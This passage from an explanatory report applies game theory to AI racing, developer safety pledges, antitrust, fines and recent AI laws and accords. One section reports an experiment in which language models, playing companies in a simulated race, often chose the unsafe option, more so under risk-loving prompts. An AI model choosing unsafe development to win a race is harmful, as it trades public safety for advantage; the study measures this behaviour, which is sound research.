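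Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 4%. Making a disaster less likely without moving the threshold favours racing. At a yearly risk of 6%, the firms may pace and avoid the risk entirely. If a new safeguard reduces the risk to 4%, they race and accept it.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope than Gan's, in which an agreement to slow down fails unless it is binding. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so none of them can respond if a rival breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond by racing. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a race lets firms that start level at the threshold pace forever if and only if each prefers that to a race at every later stage.

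Because the firms remember past behaviour, other equilibria are also possible. If the risk is constant and each firm values its own growth highly enough, the firms can sometimes do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. But if they discount the future heavily and the risk is low, no threat or promise can keep two firms that are level with each other from racing.

### Hidden progress

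The threat of a race deters a firm from speeding up only if its rival would notice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when a firm deploys its model after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't undo.

In the example with a risk of 6% a year and future profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than about 2.1 years. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. If the risk is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is. The limit is also shorter in a faster-moving industry. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the 2.1-year limit would fall to about two and a half months.

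Firms can therefore gain by letting outsiders track their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as a possible observer inside the companies. Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that two teams ran a greater risk when they knew each other's capabilities. The teams in their model chose only once, so they could use the information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to respond to what a rival did.

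A disclosure rule doesn't change the payoffs in a one-time game between the developers, so a regulator that solved only that game would expect the rule to have no effect. In the repeated game, the rule can determine whether the developers end up racing or pacing. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the model has only two firms and its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do.

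### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a repeated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played as a technology company against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice, and then saw the result. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself, whatever the other player chose. It paid 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

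The winner could also lose everything it had earned, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of its choices that were Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who finished behind did not face this risk and kept its earnings from the individual rounds.

Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found the equilibria among four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe in every round. At 90%, both start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe.

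The participants' behavior fell somewhere in between. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

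The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play. Some of the link in the first analysis may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

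The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

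### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to large language models. Software collected both players' choices before revealing either, and tracked steps and earnings. The paper compared seven models with people over the first five rounds, using 60 player records for each model. The models' average Unsafe rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The average for people was 56%.

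The table compares people and five of the models with the equilibrium among the four simple strategies. The figures are rounded, and each model's figure comes from ten races.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
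| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these five models comes close to the sharp drop at 90%. Claude Opus 5 switched more abruptly, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but its sequences of moves differed from people's. People varied far more among themselves than most of the models did.

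Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's head as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues point out that players who choose Unsafe more often also tend to get ahead, which could explain the reversal.

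The description of the company's head affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. Changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly in 97% of test questions but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22%.

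### From the laboratory to companies

In the race experiments, players mostly did not reach an equilibrium, even though the experimenter set every payoff. Groups came much closer in the experiments with charges on total pollution. Under the charge, each participant's best choice often did not depend on what the others did, and some groups had 25 rounds to find it. Participants in the race had about nine rounds to judge how one other player would act. A regulator should probably trust an equilibrium forecast less when a developer's best choice depends on how its rivals will react.

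The rates are weak evidence about companies, because a company can spend months on a decision that a participant made within two minutes, and it answers to investors, employees and courts. The experiments also left out the shared catastrophe, since only the winner could suffer a setback. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment with people can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. It is reasonable to hypothesize that developers also tend to copy a rival's last move, but testing this would require data on developers.

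### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have described in advance how they would react to their rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

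If every developer kept to a clause that obliged it to remain more careful than the rival it was reacting to, they could not cause one another to lower their requirements. But a single developer without the clause could lead the others to lower theirs.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to less, and separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

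Three of the policy's commitments depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
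| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A leader that waits while it is ahead behaves much like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Once the rival catches up in the model, both firms continue at a safe pace. Under Anthropic's policy, however, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead, unless all the relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. If Anthropic has no clear lead and one comparable rival is careless, none of the three commitments requires it to delay. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations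 too.

If every developer promised to be careful once all the others were, they could keep that promise either by all being careful or by none being careful. The promise would make it easier for them all to stay careful, but it would not get them to start. It also requires strong evidence about rivals' internal work, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little information to tell which situation applies.

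These clauses are direct evidence that two leading developers treat safety measures at least partly as strategic complements. But they are plans, which the companies can change. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, so a rival making its own choices can't assume Anthropic will respond as the current text says.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

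Six months earlier, Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) had explained why a joint slowdown could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic violation.

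The law distinguishes separate from joint responses in much the same way as game theory does. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement. Pacing does not require an agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model either, since each firm slows down only because it expects the other to do the same. But real companies would find it hard to expect this of each other without communicating, and the more they communicate, the more their restraint may look like an agreement.

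In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Felstead argues that stopping alone might count as OpenAI's own decision. But assistance would presumably need the other project's consent, so carrying out the promise could create an illegal agreement. He also notes that the conditions are too vague to tell when the promise would apply.

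Companies probably have more freedom to test one another's models and share information about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint evaluation in 2025, but only of models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have set this limit because they feared regulators. Companies that are unsure of the law may avoid even cooperation that a court would allow.

He proposes several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits damages. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, but Congress could add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also exempt the exchange of safety information from antitrust law, as it did for information about cybersecurity threats in 2015. Without new legislation, the antitrust authorities could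 replace the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024, or review individual proposals in advance.

Antitrust suspicion of coalitions is justified, because a coalition can also agree to do less for safety. Even a well-meaning coalition would respond badly to a payment designed for developers who choose separately. In the effort example with g = 0 and e = 1.5, a payment of 3 leads separate developers to choose an effort of 4, which is the best level. A coalition would choose 4 without any payment. With the payment, it would choose 7, where the developers' joint payoff before payments is as low as at an effort of 1.

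A coalition may also fail to include everyone. If only two of the three developers join and there is no payment, each of the two makes an effort of 2.5 and earns about 4.6. The third keeps its effort at 1 and earns 8, the same as it would earn if all three cooperated. It therefore gains nothing by joining, and the regulator would still need a rule for developers outside the coalition.

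## Whether the regulator moves first and keeps to its rule

Developers, whether or not they have joined an agreement, respond to a rule only if they expect the regulator to enforce it. In the leader-follower game they can rely on enforcement, because the leader can't change its choice after they act. Real regulators can postpone their rules, soften them or fail to enforce them. In several recent cases, developers also acted before there was a rule, or helped to write it.

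### The temptation to relax a rule

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that picks the best policy at every moment can do worse than one that binds itself in advance. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. If it could commit to never building dams there, people would stay away. But everyone knows that if enough people build houses there, the government will want to protect them. So people build, and the government has to pay for dams.

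The regulator in the testing example faces the same temptation, since it could save $18 million by dropping the charge after the developers have tested. Its reputation may hold it back if it sets a charge every year. Keeping its word gives it a payoff of $18 million each year, while breaking it gives $36 million once and nothing afterwards if the developers never believe it again. It therefore keeps its word as long as next year's payoff is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. A government that expects to lose the next election may not value the future that highly.

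With several developers, a deadline that the regulator might postpone can create a coordination problem. Suppose preparing for a new requirement costs each of three developers 2, and missing an enforced deadline costs 5. The regulator will postpone the deadline if at least two of them are unready, because it does not want to shut down most of the industry. If all three prepare, none gains by stopping. If none prepares, the regulator postpones, and a developer that prepared alone would waste 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the developers prefer the one in which nobody is ready.

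The regulator could rule out that equilibrium by granting extensions only to developers that had prepared, but it would have to stick to this even when most of the industry was unready. Legislators can make backing down harder by writing the deadline into law or by giving the decision to an independent agency. But rigid rules are risky in a field that changes as fast as AI. A regulator can keep some flexibility by committing to a procedure instead of a fixed requirement, as in the two-stage release rule of Guerreiro and colleagues, where new test results determine the next decision.

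### What developers can see of the rule

Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that a leader can lose its whole advantage if the follower sees its choice even slightly imperfectly. The earlier example of two firms, whose profit per unit is 12 minus their total sales, shows why. Suppose the leader can sell 6 or 4 units and the follower 3 or 4. Each cell gives the leader's profit, then the follower's.

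| | Follower sells 3 | Follower sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader sells 6 | 18; 9 | 12; 8 |
| Leader sells 4 | 20; 15 | 16; 16 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader sells 6 and earns 18. Now suppose the follower misreads the choice 5% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader sells 6 will dismiss a reading of 4 as an error and sell 3. But then the leader would rather sell 4 and earn 20. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to sell 4, as if they had moved at the same time.

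Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. This example also has an equilibrium in which the leader sells 6 about 95% of the time. The follower sells 3 whenever it reads 6, and about 43% of the time when it reads 4. The leader then earns 17.8 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that the advantage can also return if the leader has private information, for instance about its costs, because the follower then has a reason to act on its reading. In an experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, published in 2000, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell had predicted.

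These replies make the problem less worrying for regulators. Anyone can read a published law, but developers have to guess how strictly the regulator will apply it. That depends on priorities and budgets they don't know, so they have good reason to study every inspection and fine for clues.

With several developers, a little uncertainty can even help the regulator. Suppose it fines fast developers in the careful-or-fast game, and each developer has a slightly different private estimate of the fine. A developer that is close to indifferent can't tell whether its rivals' estimates are higher or lower than its own, so it should consider zero, one and two careful rivals equally likely. With one careful rival expected on average, being careful lowers its expected payoff by 2, so a fine above 2 is enough to make it careful. If everyone knew the fine exactly, only a fine above 6 would rule out the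 all-fast equilibrium. This argument comes from the theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. It requires developers to think it possible that being careful is best whatever their rivals do, and also possible that being fast is. It also requires that the size of the fine doesn't reveal what the regulator expects to happen.

Sometimes developers cannot read the rule. After President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, the US government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems but kept it confidential. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers objected. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In its September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the group asked Trump to publish the framework. A developer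 that hasn't seen the framework has to guess what rule it is responding to, and can't judge what its better-informed rivals will do.

### Fines and the chance of paying them

In the careful-or-fast game, a developer that expects both rivals to be fast loses 6 by being careful. The fine needed to guarantee that all three are careful depends on how many violators the regulator can punish.

| Whom the regulator punishes | Fine that leaves only the careful outcome |
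|---|---|
| Every fast developer | Above 6 |
| Each fast developer with a probability of 25% | Above 24 |
| One fast developer, chosen at random | Above 18 |
| One fast developer, in an announced order | Above 6 |

If each violator has a 25% chance of paying, the fine must exceed 24 for the expected penalty to outweigh the 6 that a developer loses by being careful. A different problem arises if the regulator has enough staff to pursue only one case. With a fine of 12, it is an equilibrium for all three developers to be careful, because a developer that was fast alone would certainly pay. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to be fast, because each violation lowers the others' chance of being fined. Each developer then has a one-in-three chance of paying 12, so it expects to lose only 4, which is less than the 6 it would lose by being careful. Only a fine above 18 rules out this second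 equilibrium.

The regulator can avoid needing the higher fine by announcing whom it will pursue. Suppose it will punish A if A is fast, B if only B and C are fast, and C if C alone is fast. A fine just above 6 then wins over first A, then B and then C, as a divide-and-conquer offer would, except that the regulator pays nothing and collects nothing. However, A may complain of being singled out, and the order fails if A is a company the government would hesitate to punish, such as an important military supplier.

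The developers must also believe that the regulator will collect the fine. Suppose legal action costs the regulator 8, and the fine goes to the treasury. Once a developer has moved fast, the regulator gains nothing by pursuing it except a reputation for keeping its word. Letting the regulator keep part of the fine, or allowing injured parties to sue, makes the threat more credible.

Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save on inspections by combining a low chance of detection with a very large fine. This works only if the fine is no larger than the law allows and the company can pay.

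### Recent rules compared

Five recent rules and agreements differ in who acted first, who wrote them and what happens to a developer that ignores them.

| Rule | What came first | Who drafted it | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers had already released such models | EU institutions | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the riskiest models, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
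| EU code of practice for these models | The Act | Independent experts, after consulting developers and others | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Leading developers' own safety policies | State legislators | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
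| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers' policies and SB 53 | State legislators, with changes by the governor | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Companies' proposal | Meta's chief executive, with help from Nvidia's and from officials | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary | None stated |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Developers therefore moved first with their early models, and the regulator moved first only for later ones. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

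The percentage makes a large difference to big companies. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. If it thought the chance of paying was 25%, the fine alone would deter it from violations worth less than €375 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. At the same odds, a single $1 million fine in California would deter only violations worth less than $250,000. SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, or about lawsuits that use a violation as evidence, than about fines.

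Most leading developers signed the European code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The code therefore works partly by reducing developers' uncertainty about what the Commission will accept when it enforces the Act.

The Commission has kept less firmly to the Act's timetable for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The rules for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, in many cases until December 2027. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, so the regulators were partly responsible for the delay. Companies that had prepared on time gained less from doing so than they expected, and may be slower to prepare for the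 next deadline. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Under SB 53, the state enforces promises that developers write in their own frameworks. This could let a developer commit to high effort, which it cannot do in the effort example, and so lead its rivals to do more. But the commitment is weak, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, since they risk a fine only for breaking promises they have made.

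New York's legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After lobbying by technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's and cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner a week earlier. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped to shape, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended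 the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

Trump's one-page AI safety agreement asks each company to set up safety controls at four levels, including checks by outsiders and supervision by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

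The original text had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
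| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last commitment is especially weak, since the White House promises only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* shows. Gan's model implies that even full compliance would do little to slow the race, because the accord leaves each company free to choose its speed.

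The government did not commit to anything in the Accord that would change the companies' payoffs, so it is not a leader in the model's sense. It acted more like a leader that recommends an outcome and relies on the followers to prefer it. This could still work for companies that are willing to pay for audits as long as their rivals do too. The new dates help because each company can find out in January whether the others have hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to find out whether the audits are any good.

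Trump expects the companies to enforce the agreement themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." A company would punish a rival's violation mainly by abandoning its own restraint. The threat would deter violations, but carrying it out would make AI less safe.

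The government may yet take a more active role. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its heads is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might face legal consequences. The Accord also mentions future laws or regulations. If the companies think a weak response now will lead to a strict law later, they have a reason to comply even without a fine.

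### Developers who help write the rule

In the leader-follower game, the developers take the rule as given. If they can influence it, they also choose what kind of rule to lobby for before the leader moves.

The testing example shows that they need not want the weakest rule. With a charge of $x million per missing week, each developer tests for 2x weeks and its payoff in millions is

2x² − 20x.

At the regulator's best charge of $6 million, each developer loses $48 million. Developers lose the most, $50 million each, when the charge is $5 million. But at $10 million they lose nothing, because they all test for the full 20 weeks, so nobody pays the charge and nobody loses customers by being delayed more than the others. Developers in this example would lobby for no charge at all or for a much higher one. The regulator would be better off with the higher charge than with none, but a charge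 of $6 million is better for it than either.

In practice, a delay that applies to every developer still has drawbacks, and lobbying has often weakened rules. A draft of the June 2026 executive order gave the government 90 days to review a new model before release. Trump cancelled the signing in May, and Fortune (2026) reported that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. PPC Land attributes the delay in signing to resistance from the industry and from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and notes that the final order cut the review period to 30 days.

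Developers have also proposed complete rules, such as the plan for a federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, which Khan (2026) analyzed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan would require a government evaluation before each release of an advanced model, but the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the evaluators had enough staff and tools to keep up. Several developers could overwhelm the evaluators if they released models at the same time, just as violators in the careful-or-fast game overwhelm a regulator that can pursue only one case.

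Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Because of that power, Khan calls the proposal a sharply different answer from OpenAI's.

Regulators have good reason to listen to such proposals, since developers know far more about their own costs and systems. But a developer chooses which information to share, and it can favor rules that burden its rivals more than itself. A required evaluation, for example, burdens a small company more than a large one that already runs similar tests. Khan makes the related point that OpenAI's plan does not settle who pays for compliance or how large a model must be before the rules apply. Publishing the drafts early lets competitors and outside experts point out such effects, as Khan did for OpenAI's plan 16 days after it appeared.

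### Several regulators at once

AI developers usually sell in many jurisdictions, each of which can set its own rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this in *AI regulation* as a game in three steps. A government regulates what happens on its territory, companies comply or move the regulated activity elsewhere, and the government then either tolerates the move or extends its rule to activity abroad. Companies may also leave the market. Moving is easier for digital services than for factories. For instance, Google scanned books in the United States, where the law was more favorable, and showed the results to European users as well.

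A strict government can sometimes set the standard for everyone. Suppose a developer in the careful-or-fast game earns money in two equally large markets, only one of which has a fine for being fast. If its rivals are fast, being careful costs it 3 in each market. It will be careful in both only if three things are true:

- the fine is above 6, so that it is cheaper to be careful everywhere than to pay;
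- making a separate version for the strict market costs more than 3, because it could otherwise be careful there and fast elsewhere;
- its profit in the strict market is above 6, because it would otherwise rather leave.

Economists and lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the strict market is the European Union. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unlikely for AI, at least in the short to medium term, because other countries have too much at stake to accept European rules. They point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe, and they expect a fragmented system with occasional cooperation between countries that share interests. The effect may be stronger for rules about training and testing models than for rules about what a product may do, because training a second model costs far more than changing a setting for one region.

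Governments can also rely on one another too much. Suppose either of two governments could make all developers careful by spending 12 on inspections, and each would gain 15. Each would inspect if the other would not, but prefers to let the other pay. If each expects the other to act, neither inspects. Governments may also compete to attract developers by offering weaker rules. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland drew technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, while other EU countries bore part of the cost.

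Within the United States, Congress can settle the matter by overriding the states. OpenAI's plan asks Congress to do this for state laws that cover the same safety risks. One federal rule would be easier to follow than many state laws, but Khan warns that if Congress removed the state laws before federal evaluators had working methods, developers would face no effective rule in the meantime. The prospect of a federal law already weakens the states' commitment, because developers may hope that California's rules will not last.

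### When a developer leads

An early proposal to apply the leader-follower model to AI lets companies move first in some cases. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, model one regulator and one company. They suggest that companies should lead in civilian uses, such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't foresee how the technology will develop. They would have the regulator lead in military and safety-critical uses, and whenever a system's capabilities exceed a threshold. They report no numerical results and leave the case of several companies for later work.

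Zhang and colleagues treat the first move as society's to assign, but in practice it often goes to whoever first does something hard to undo. Suppose a system will cause harm worth 10 unless the regulator orders its withdrawal. The regulator loses 2 by withdrawing it if only a few people use it, and 15 if millions depend on it. The regulator will then withdraw a small release but tolerate a large one, so the developer does best by releasing to millions at once. A limit on the size of the first release would prevent this. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, commits itself even more firmly, because nobody can recall the copies.

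A developer can also use the first move to protect others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI developer is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The followers are an attacker, who only needs a working exploit, and a defender, who has to find and patch each flaw, test the patch and then wait for users to install it. The developer commits to giving only the defender access to the new model for a set number of weeks. Its payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

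Giving both sides a new AI model at the same time does not help the defender much, because the attacker speeds up too. As the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the modeled frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 per week. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is to give the defender a 24-week head start, which lowers the frequency to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

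This leader has an easier problem than most regulators. The defender's loss is always the attacker's gain, and in such games each side gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so the optimistic and pessimistic solutions are practically the same. But the 168-day figure is uncertain. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the best head start is 84 days. Landolt and colleagues based the models' abilities on estimates by five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1. They also set the loss from delay within the range where a limited head start is best. When they varied the experts' estimates but not this loss, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

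The model also assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses and has no rivals. If a competitor releases a similar AI model to everyone in week 10, the attacker can use that one, and the remaining 14 weeks of the head start no longer protect anyone. The first developer would then want to end the head start early, and a defender who foresaw this would plan for a shorter one. A developer can therefore commit to a long head start only if its rivals are well behind or a common rule makes them wait too.
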